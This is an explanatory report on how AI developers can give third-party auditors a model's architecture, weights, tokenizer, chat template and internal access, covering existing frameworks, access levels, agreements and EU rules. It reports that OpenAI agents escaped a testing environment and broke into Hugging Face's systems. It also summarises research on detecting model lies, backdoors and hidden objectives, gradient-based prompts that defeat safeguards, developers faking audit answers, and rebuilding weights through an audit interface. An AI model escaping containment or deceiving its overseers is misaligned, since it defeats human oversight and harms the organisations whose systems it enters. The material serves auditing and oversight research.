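# Standard formats for declaring an AI model's architecture and weights to third-party auditors

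## What an auditor needs in order to run someone else's model

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI model, or of the methods behind it, against a set of requirements. A third-party auditor works outside the company that built the model, and may be a government institute, a research group or a commercial firm. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reported that, as far as the public record showed, voluntary audits of leading private models had consisted mainly of putting questions to the model and judging the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often still relied mainly on this method.

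A model may have a harmful ability that no test prompt brings out. An auditor has a better chance of finding it if they can retrain the model slightly or watch its internal values while it runs. To do either, they need the model running where their own tools can access it. Running it there requires its architecture (the sequence of mathematical operations it performs, with their sizes and connections), its weights (the numbers learned in training, which files store as named arrays, or tensors) and the conditions under which it normally runs. Formats for all of these already exist, but engineers designed them for deploying models, publishing them or securing the software supply chain, which only partly overlap with auditing.

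### From prompt to token

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. A chatbot generates its replies by repeating that step.

Before a chat model receives a user's question, a rule called the chat template arranges the system instructions, the user's messages and any tool results into a single text, with special markers to show who is speaking. *Chat templates*, from the widely used model-sharing website Hugging Face, explains that this is needed because even a model trained for conversation only continues one sequence of tokens. The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

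The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by weights, lets vectors at different positions affect one another (attention), and applies some functions that have no learned weights. Jifeng Wu's *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) gives an example configuration for a Llama-type model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers.

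After the last layer, one more multiplication produces the logits, the raw scores for the next token. Wu's example model would produce 32,000 of them at each step. The inference engine, which is the software that loads a model and produces its outputs, turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose. If only two tokens were possible, with logits of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. The engine draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and computes the next logits. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The tokenizer then turns the sequence of tokens back into text.

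### The files, and what goes wrong without them

An open-weight release is the nearest public equivalent to what an auditor would want. The developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, along with most of what a stranger needs to run them. Qwen, the model group of the Chinese company Alibaba, published Qwen3-8B as a 16.4 GB folder, nearly all of which is weights. The configuration file, which holds settings such as the layer count, takes up 728 bytes, and the file of generation settings takes up 239 bytes.

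An auditor who lacks the weight files can still build the model from its configuration and code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes how the company's Transformers library constructs the layers, fills them with random numbers, and then loads the trained weights over them. Without the last step, the model runs but outputs nonsense. This untrained model may help an auditor check that measuring tools attach in the right places, but it gives no information about how the trained model behaves.

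An auditor who receives only the weights is hardly better off. For example, if the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 are set out as a square with 1 and 2 in the top row, multiplying the input (1, −1) by them gives (−1, −1). Some software stores such squares with rows and columns swapped, and read that way, the same weights give (−2, −2). If the layer then replaces negative values with zero, as many layers do, the output is (0, 0) either way. A weight file records the numbers, the shape of the array and a name such as "model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight", but not which calculation to perform. Wu makes the same point about the names, which are only conventions until code interprets them.

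An auditor needs the configuration file, among other things, because some settings can't be worked out from the weight tensors. The number of layers is clear from the tensors' names, and the width of the vectors from their shapes, but the number of attention heads can be ambiguous. Attention splits its vectors into separate "heads", and Wu's example has 32 heads of 128 numbers each. A model with 64 heads of 64 numbers would have weight tensors of exactly the same shapes, provided it also had 16 key and value heads instead of the example's 8. An auditor who guessed wrong could load the weights and run the model without seeing an error message, but the answers would be bad because of the wrong setting rather than the developer's model.

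Even a correct configuration file does not define the computation. It contains sizes and switches. Modular, which makes a rival inference engine, warns its users that the file contains neither the graph of operations nor the weights, so anyone moving a model to its engine has to write the architecture code. For well-known designs, the release does not include that code. The configuration names a model type, and the Transformers library supplies its own implementation of that type. This works because the design is public. A frontier developer's private architecture is not in any public library, so an auditor who received its weights and configuration without the model code would have to reconstruct the design by hand.

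Developers of unusual models can include their own Python files in a release. The auditor's machine then downloads and runs that code, but Hugging Face allows this only after the user sets an option called "trust_remote_code". The company also advises users to load a fixed revision, because the code in a repository can change after someone has inspected it. Both precautions seem at least as sensible in an audit, where the code comes from the developer being examined.

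Without the tokenizer, an auditor could run the model on sequences of numbers but couldn't tell what the inputs or outputs meant. A tokenizer from another model with the same vocabulary size is perhaps worse, because it produces valid numbers that stand for the wrong words.

The chat template is easy to overlook because a model still answers without it. Hugging Face's guide compares two models that different groups fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. One was trained with instruction markers around each user message, and the other with a label at the start of each speaker's turn. According to the guide, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. An auditor could mistake this for a lack of ability. Templates can also be long. The one for OpenAI's open-weight model *gpt-oss-20b* is 16.7 kB, about nine times the size of the configuration file.

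The engine uses generation settings only at the end, when it picks a token. An auditor who lacks them can compute the right logits and still fail to reproduce the text that users see. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* lists the defaults for the model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering: a temperature of 0.6, a choice among at most the 20 most likely tokens (top-k), and a further cut to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.95 (top-p). The same page tells users never to use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, because it makes the output worse and can cause endless repetition. This is a problem for auditors, who might well choose greedy decoding to make their tests repeatable.

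A folder like this describes a model but not the service around it. The developer's product may add system instructions, tools and filters that block certain questions or answers. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who can only question the system cannot study those filters separately from the model. An auditor who has only the folder can study the model but not the filters.

### Declarations, runnable packages and "model specs"

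A runnable package is the set of files that lets another party run the model. A declaration is a developer's written description of the model, with lines such as "A transformer with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000." People can read a declaration, and software can perhaps check its fields, but nobody can run it.

A package that runs perfectly is of limited use to an auditor who has no declaration to hold the developer to, and without the package the auditor has to take the developer's word for what is declared. With both, some checks are trivial. For example, an auditor can count the layers in the weight files and compare the result with the declared number. A little checking is also possible without the files. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have recovered a model's vector width from its logits alone, so an auditor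 who receives logits from the developer's own system could test the declared width.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, including which instructions they should follow, what they should refuse, and how they should treat users. An auditor may want to test a model against such a document, but it would not help them load the weights.

### Lists that already exist

The closest things to a list of contents for an audit package come from other fields, such as model hosting. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* lists what Amazon's cloud service needs before it will host a customer's model: weights in the safetensors format, the necessary configuration files and, for a custom chat template, one of three accepted file forms. These files are effectively a runnable package, though the list is meant for deployment.

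The fullest list of model components comes from work on publishing models. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) proposed *The Model Openness Framework* to stop companies from calling models "open source" when they had released little beyond the architecture and the final weights. The framework ranks a release by how much of the development process it includes and by its licences. LF AI & Data, a body within the Linux Foundation, turned the framework into formal requirements with 17 components in *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). Class III is the lowest class, and each higher class adds to the one below.

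| Class | Components it adds | Uses the specification lists |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture; final model parameters; technical report; evaluation results; model card (uses, test results and risks of the model); data card (summary of the data); sample outputs (optional) | Unrestricted use, products, fine-tuning, optimisation |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understanding training, validating benchmark claims, faster inference |
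| I, Open Science Model | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate model parameters; model metadata (optional) | End-to-end analysis and auditing, reproducing a similar model, exploring the data |

The specification helps an auditor by requiring the architecture as code, even if the accompanying report also describes it, and the weights in a format that popular software can load. But inference code and tokenizers appear only at Class II, where the specification only recommends tokenizers. A developer could therefore meet every Class III requirement without supplying what an auditor needs to give the model text input. The list also has no separate entry for a chat template, though inference code could include one because it covers the processing of inputs.

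The specification mentions auditing only at Class I, where the developer must also provide its training data. A company that would let an auditor run its model in confidence may be unwilling to share that data, and the open licences that the framework requires for code and weights rule out a confidential handover anyway. The framework does ask for a machine-readable file describing the release, but the file's "architecture" field takes a word such as "transformer", which is far too little information for an auditor to build the model.

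### What "access" covers

Agreements between developers and auditors tend to define levels of access instead of listing files. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as token probabilities or some of the activations (internal values that pass between layers). White-box access lets the auditor examine or alter the model's internal computation, whether or not the auditor holds a copy of the weights.

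Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, it permits all the attacks, interpretability methods and fine-tuning that full access permits. A runnable package may therefore never leave the developer's premises, although someone still has to set it up in a form that the auditor's tools can work with.

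Other papers define these levels of access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits white-box access to activations, weights and architecture, and puts source code and custom fine-tuning in a separate category. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as white-box, but typically not the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for logs, prompts and records of tool use without any model internals. An auditor whose contract promised grey-box access could reasonably expect token probabilities but receive server logs. Naming the files in the contract would avoid this problem.

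### Is there a format made for audits?

Several public bodies have written guidance on testing other people's models, mostly about the evaluator's side of the work. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers third-party evaluators shared ways of measuring advanced AI. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, covers what evaluators should disclose about their own tests. NIST, the US standards agency, has outlined a proposed standard for testing and validating AI systems.

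Rules about access are more relevant but still general. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it, and AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, asks for "sufficient technical access" to whatever the evaluator is assessing. Neither requirement specifies which files a developer should prepare. Charnock and colleagues also wrote in January 2026 that there was no common framework even for describing levels of access. An agreed file format therefore seems unlikely, though a developer and an auditor may have worked one out in private, and a public one could have appeared since.

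## Choosing between documents, remote access and a copy of the model

Before anyone prepares files for an audit, the developer and the auditor have to decide what the auditor will receive, which depends on what the auditor wants to find out. To check whether a company followed its own release policy, an auditor needs records and interviews, and a copy of the weights would not help. To find out whether a little retraining would restore an ability the developer had trained away, the auditor needs to change the weights, but can do that on the developer's machines.

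Documents are the easiest thing to hand over, and an auditor can learn a fair amount from them. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, an auditor given an architecture without its weights could see what goes into the system, what comes out and how the parts connect. When the social media platform X published its recommendation system in this form, outsiders learned that half of a user's content came from accounts the user followed. An auditor can spot warning signs in an architecture, or in the training data and procedures, but can't tell from them what the finished model will do, because each can lead to many different models.

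The auditor needs access to the trained model to study its behaviour. They might get it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's software. A basic API returns only text, but a fuller one could return logits, activations or gradients (measures of how much a small change in one number would change another). The auditor could instead receive all the files and run the model themselves.

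| Audit question | Least access likely to be enough | What the developer has to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its own safety policy? | Documents, records and interviews | A declaration, internal test reports and decision logs |
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Outputs, with many queries | An API with generous usage limits, plus the system instructions and generation settings |
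| Can the model do something dangerous when asked? | Outputs, including those of a version without safeguards | An API to both versions, plus the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let a model carry out a task) |
| How likely is a rare answer? | Logits or token probabilities | An API that returns scores, plus the tokenizer and chat template |
| Is the model lying? | Activations from a late layer | Layer names, and a way to run a fixed text through the model |
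| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Activations from early and late layers | Layer names and activations for the whole stack |
| Which strange inputs make the safeguards fail? | Gradients | Model code that can compute them |
| Would retraining bring out a hidden ability? | Fine-tuning | Training code, tested training settings and a data format |
| Does a result hold on a machine that the developer doesn't control? | A copy | The full runnable package |

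Only the question about the developer's machines clearly calls for a copy, but a copy has other advantages. An auditor who has one can repeat a test months later, after the developer has retired the model, and can run it without the developer watching. However, nobody can recall a stolen copy of a frontier model, so developers will probably refuse to provide copies in most cases. In practice, people mostly argue about whether auditors should see only the model's outputs or its internals as well.

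### Are outputs enough?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model. Queries provide evidence about the specific model that people will use, and they let the auditor test situations that haven't come up yet. The developer doesn't have to reveal its secrets, and the auditor can reuse the same tests on models with different designs and after a developer changes its architecture. An auditor who only sends questions and reads answers needs no description of the architecture, and therefore no standard format for one.

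The paper proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that the system complies with the law, and decides how often they are willing to reject it wrongly. They can then work out how much evidence they need, and ask for deeper access if queries alone can't provide it.

Casper and colleagues think that queries will often be inadequate for an audit, partly because there are too many possible inputs to test. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could receive about 10^45 different ten-token prompts, so auditors can only test the ones they think of. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain itself is not much use either, since its explanations tend not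 to match how it reached the answer.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can search more efficiently for inputs that produce a forbidden answer, using gradients to find which changes to an input would push the model towards one. Words are discrete, so the auditor can use gradients to shortlist word swaps and then try them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. The auditor can also alter the model's internal vectors directly. These are continuous, so gradients can guide the changes without a shortlist.

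Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only ask the model questions can only collect cases where it didn't pander. An auditor with access to activations, the model's internal vectors, could train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do so, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence, though a weak classifier could miss information that the model does use, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

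Auditors without internal access can still get some of these benefits. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, for example, came from researchers who used gradients to attack an open model and then tried the same prompts on the closed ones. But this only works for attacks, and an auditor can't learn what is hidden in a private model by fine-tuning an open one.

The two papers agree that queries are necessary and sometimes insufficient. They differ more on whether an auditor can trust the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box audit results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which assumes that the developer passes on the model's actual outputs. Sarah Cen, one of its two authors, has since helped run an experiment in which the developer does not pass on the actual outputs.

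### What the experiments found

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how far inside a model an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how much compute the auditor could apply to the results. They represented the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task, and measured compute by the number of weights in the probe. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the logits or token probabilities, then the activations of the layer nearest the output, then those of layers progressively closer to the input. They ran every combination of access level, number of queries and compute 64 times.

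One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, and E means the average. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and with reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small benefit makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them.

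In another task, the developer cheated by answering queries about one input with the model's response to a different one, chosen to give the opposite answer while looking plausible. The probe had to pick out the swapped responses. The researchers measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With answers alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it made. On average, the logits added 0.08 to the AUROC, the layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

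The average is only about 0.69, although it includes the weakest probes. The set-up is also difficult for the auditor, who sees a single yes-or-no answer from an unfamiliar model. Someone reading paragraphs of text might notice that they didn't fit the question. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that black-box answers are faithful. Goyal and colleagues suggest that internals help because faking many layers of activations would be harder for a developer than flipping one answer.

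The remaining task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The system instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Access to the layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts. Results varied considerably by model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where deeper layers continued to improve the score.

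These scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the same probes on other kinds of lies. The average with full access and the most data dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, models answered differently under pressure than in neutral conditions. Probes trained on the most data scored about chance on it (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral), and extra access made the scores worse. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive more than the lying itself, and an auditor with excellent access could also confuse the two.

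The experiment has other limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input numbers each. The researchers also knew the right answers and could train the probes on them, which a real auditor often couldn't do. The study didn't test access beyond activations, so it doesn't show what gradients, fine-tuning or a copy of the model would add. However, a better probe might score higher with the same access, which is why Goyal and colleagues call their scores a lower bound.

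Different audits needed activations from different layers, which matters when designing an access format. An API that returned only the last layer's activations would have worked well for the lie detector, but the cheating detector would have lost the signal from the layer nearest the input. The lie detector also required running a recorded reply back through the model, which many chat APIs aren't built to do.

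An earlier study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), came closer to a real audit. Teams investigated a language model that had an objective unknown to them. As Goyal and colleagues recount, a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while a team limited to an API did not. This supports deeper access, but a contest between a few teams can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered. If the training data was the main reason the team succeeded, even a perfect format for sharing weights wouldn't reproduce that success, because a runnable package doesn't contain the training data.

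### Keeping the weights on the developer's machines

The simplest way to give an auditor internal access without giving them a copy of the model is to have them work at the developer's office. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. An AI auditor could work in a secure room with the developer's own tools, which is more flexible than an API and makes the model harder to leak.

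Auditors who work on site may still get little access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reports that the researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

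A remote interface lets auditors run their own code alongside the model on the developer's machine and get back only the results. Academic researchers already work like this on open-weight models with NNsight, a Python library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service that hosts large models. The researcher refers to a layer by name and specifies what to read or change there. NNsight collects these instructions and sends them to NDIF, which carries them out while the model runs and returns the values the researcher asked to keep.

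Before sending the code, the researcher can check it on their own computer using a version of the model without weights. For a private model, this again requires the configuration and the model code, so remote access lets the developer keep the weights private but still requires them to describe the architecture. Casper and colleagues discuss a related proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, develop their tests on those, and then submit the tests to be run on the real versions. The mock model would need to match the real model's layer names and shapes, or the tests would fail.

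If auditors are to use the same tools on several companies' models, a common interface would have to offer at least the following:

- Activations by layer name. The auditor supplies a text and asks for the vector h at a named point in the model. The name needs an exact definition, since a vector read before a rescaling step differs from one read after it. Goyal and colleagues specified depths instead, such as 60% or 97% of the way through the network, and this worked on four different models.
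- Gradients. The auditor chooses a score L, such as the probability of a forbidden answer, and receives ∂L/∂h, which says how L would respond to a small change in each number of h.
- Interventions. The auditor replaces h with h + αv partway through a run and lets the later layers continue. Suppose v is a direction that seems to represent deception. If the model becomes more deceptive as α grows, the auditor has better evidence than a mere correlation.
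- Fine-tuning. The machine repeatedly replaces the weights W with W − η ∂L/∂W, where η is a small step size and L measures the error on the auditor's examples. It then keeps the altered model separate from the original.

Fine-tuning is probably the hardest of these to standardise. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding training settings that work. An auditor who had to guess the settings might conclude that a model lacked some ability when the retraining had gone badly, so the developer should supply its tested settings with the interface.

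A developer that runs an auditor's code without reading it exposes its most valuable files to a program it hasn't checked, but if it reads the code, it learns what the tests are. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests, so that it can't prepare for them next time.

Secure enclaves are meant to satisfy both the developer and the auditor. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the tests, and only results that both have agreed to release come out. The hardware can also sign a statement of what it is running, which may help prove the model's identity. For frontier models, enclaves are still mostly at the research stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that OpenMined, whose PySyft software manages such exchanges,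 has tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA H100 chips, but only with small models that weren't in production. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient for large computations.

### Could an auditor rebuild the model?

Developers worry that an auditor with enough internal access could work out the weights without ever downloading them. The arithmetic shows that this is possible. Suppose a layer multiplies vectors of 4,096 numbers by a weight matrix W, and the interface shows the auditor the vector x going in and the vector y coming out. Each token gives them one equation, y = Wx. Once they have 4,096 tokens with suitably different inputs, they can put the inputs side by side in a matrix X and the outputs in a matrix Y, and solve for the weights:

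W = Y X⁻¹

That takes about 3,000 words. The auditor would have to repeat the process for every matrix in the model, and rounding would make the answer slightly inexact, but the process is not difficult. Casper and colleagues warn that withholding the weights is not enough to prevent this kind of reconstruction. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which people recovered parts of models, and in some cases weights, from less direct information.

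However, this method requires the auditor to take away at least as many numbers as the matrix contains, so a developer could guard against it by limiting how much data leaves the machine. Real audits may need very little data. Goyal and colleagues' lie detector used 256 numbers per transcript at each of six depths, or about 4.6 million numbers for 3,000 transcripts. That is less than 0.01% of the 70 billion weights in the Llama model they tested. But the researchers first had to average and compress the raw activations, which were much larger. An auditor could stay within such a limit only if the developer's machine ran that step, so a remote interface that runs the auditor's code is safer here than one that only sends out activations on request.

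A limit on exports wouldn't stop people from training imitations of a model on its ordinary text outputs, a risk that exists with or without auditors. It also wouldn't protect the architecture, since a configuration file may be smaller than a short email and a person can memorise the important parts. To protect the architecture, the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and measures such as temporary accounts and records of what the auditor did. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk here than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

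They also think that sharing a small subset of the weights would be unlikely to pose a significant security risk, and they suggest that someone should adjudicate when a developer objects to a request. That seems more sensible than ruling out internal access altogether, because the danger comes mainly from what leaves the machine, and a developer can restrict that while still letting the auditor compute what they need.

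### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two groups have proposed ready-made access levels, so an auditor and a developer don't have to negotiate each of these points separately. Charnock and colleagues define three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. The levels cover how the auditor can use the model, what the auditor learns about it and how long the audit lasts.

| Level | Access to the model | Time |
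|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, to versions saved during training and to a version without harmlessness training; raw reasoning; the ability to switch filters off | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the auditor's data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities and the filters' responses | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with the auditor's own definition of error and full access to the filters | More than 20 business days |

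Auditors also receive more written information at each level, from the system instructions at AL1 to full internal test reports at AL3. Charnock and colleagues believe that the levels match the EU code of practice's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. In January 2026, they judged that companies could clearly provide AL2 access. Audits had often been much shorter than even AL1 requires. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example.

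The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence other people can place in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, the auditor works for a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence. AAL-3 requires white-box access to all the company's models over several years, and AAL-4 aims to give reliable conclusions even if the company is trying hard to cheat. The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

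More access doesn't automatically bring more assurance. An auditor might have activations and gradients for three weeks and still have to take the company's word that this was the model its customers used. Both schemes also leave the technical details unspecified. A developer could promise AL3 and provide activations with undocumented layer names, which would technically grant the access but leave the auditor unable to do much with it.

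### What developers have agreed to

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had several kinds of access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, access to raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. It also gave METR a guide for third-party assessors on setting up the harness for Codex, its coding agent. The guide suggests that OpenAI expects to repeat this kind of evaluation. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public account of the work.

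Anthropic went much further on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access, according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions that may cover customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The redactions apply to publication, so METR's staff may be able to study architectural details that they can't publish. Readers would then have to trust METR's judgement about those details, and another auditor couldn't use the published report to set up the same model.

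Employee-level access also avoids the format problem to some extent. An auditor who works on a company computer with the company's own tools doesn't need a portable description of the model. But they need time to learn those tools, and may have to learn different ones at the next company. They also depend on software written by the people they are auditing.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that, depending on the evaluation, they will receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and will talk to its researchers. The work differs between assessors:

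- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the insides of models during training.

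Goodfire's part is the most relevant to access formats because its researchers will analyse the models' internals with Goodfire's own platform. Someone therefore has to connect that platform to a private architecture, and a common interface would make this easier. In January, Charnock and colleagues said that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire's work would seem to change that, but it looks more like technical help than an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

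The agreements have drawn criticism because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR said in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal.

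*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Under Apollo's conditions, which the post quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied to critics that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI is right that there are no standards, but that doesn't explain why the access is narrower than Altman promised.

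### What the European Commission can demand

These companies chose their own terms, but in the EU the law gives the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or to appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how this works. Article 2 of the regulation concerns access to the model itself, whereas the EU's documentation form collects written answers about the model.

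Under Article 2, the access may include APIs, internal access, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it, which sounds very much like reading activations and intervening on them. It may request every level of access the developer's own employees have. Developers must not impose technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also require them to switch off logging that could track its tests, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation.

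This is broader than anything in OpenAI's agreements, but it applies only to the Commission and its experts, and the access has to suit the purpose of the particular evaluation. The experts must have adequate security arrangements. When judging their independence, the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators with the most experience inside these companies may therefore find it harder to qualify.

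The regulation doesn't name a file format or define an interface. A developer required to provide "access to model weights" might offer files that only its own software could read, although the rule against material constraints would presumably prevent this. The Commission must specify the technical means, tools, components and deadline in each decision, and it can add minimum requirements for speed and capacity. It could use those decisions to require named layers, gradients or a complete runnable package, but for now its staff would have to write the technical specification themselves.

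## Writing the declaration

Whatever access an auditor gets, the developer still has to identify the model in writing and describe how it works. The EU already has a form for this, although it was not designed for outside auditors.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists what regulators can see, and Annex XII lists what the developer must give to "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two lists in a Model Documentation Form. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't listed.

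The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out the rules for the Form. A signatory must have all the information ready when it puts a model on the EU market, but can use a different layout. It must update the record when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. An auditor with access to those versions could see how the company's description changed over time. Models under free and open-source licences are mostly exempt, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must provide further documentation under a separate section of Annex XI.

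### Who receives which answers

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* covers everything from energy use to copyright licences. These are the fields that matter most for architecture and weights:

| Field | What the developer writes | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | A general description (20 words recommended) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
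| Design specifications | Key specifications, with the reasons and assumptions behind them (100 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total model size | Number of parameters, to at least two significant figures | Yes | No | No |
| Size range | One of eight bands, such as 5 to 15 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model authenticity | Evidence such as a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) or a service's web address, where available | Yes | Yes | No |
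| Required hardware | Hardware needed to use the model, with versions (100 words) | No | No | Yes |
| Required software | Software needed to use the model, with versions (100 words) | No | No | Yes |
| Additional assets | Any inference code, training code or data that the developer makes available | Yes | No | Yes |

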